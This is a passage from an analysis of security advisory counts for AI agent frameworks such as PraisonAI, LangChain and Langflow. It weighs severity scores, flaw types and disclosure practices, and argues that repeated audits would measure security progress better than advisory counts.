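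Popularity alone doesn't explain the number of advisories. LangChain and its related packages had six in these six months, compared with PraisonAI's 120, even though one of those packages, LangGraph, has around 50 million downloads a month. LangChain's code may be sounder, researchers may have found its more obvious flaws earlier, or they may have examined it less closely during this period.

Severity scores for AI tools could be too high because scorers assume the worst case about what users connect to a framework. Costa checked that the advisories had fixes and detailed descriptions, and concluded that the gap in severity reflects the flaws themselves. But a well-documented flaw can still have an inflated score.

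The types of flaw are better evidence than the severity scores because they depend less on the scorer's judgement. Roughly a third of the AI advisories concern missing logins or broken access control, while the most common weakness in web software is cross-site scripting, which usually does less harm. This suggests that at least part of the gap in severity is real.

Disclosure practices also affect the totals. On October 29, IBM published CVE records for 29 other Langflow flaws, so a monthly chart would show a jump caused by IBM's publishing schedule. PraisonAI and Open WebUI have published a fixed version for all 198 of their advisories, and that openness partly explains their high ranking. But missing passwords and repeated code-execution flaws are signs of immaturity however many advisories a project publishes.

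A project may have no CVEs because it is secure, because no one has audited it, or because its serious flaws never received CVEs, as happened with Microsoft Agent Framework.

Repeated audits would measure progress better than advisory counts. If auditors examined PraisonAI again a year later with the same methods and found far fewer flaws in both its old and new code, that would be good evidence that its developers had learned to avoid them. Without such an audit, a drop in advisories could just mean that researchers had moved on to another project.
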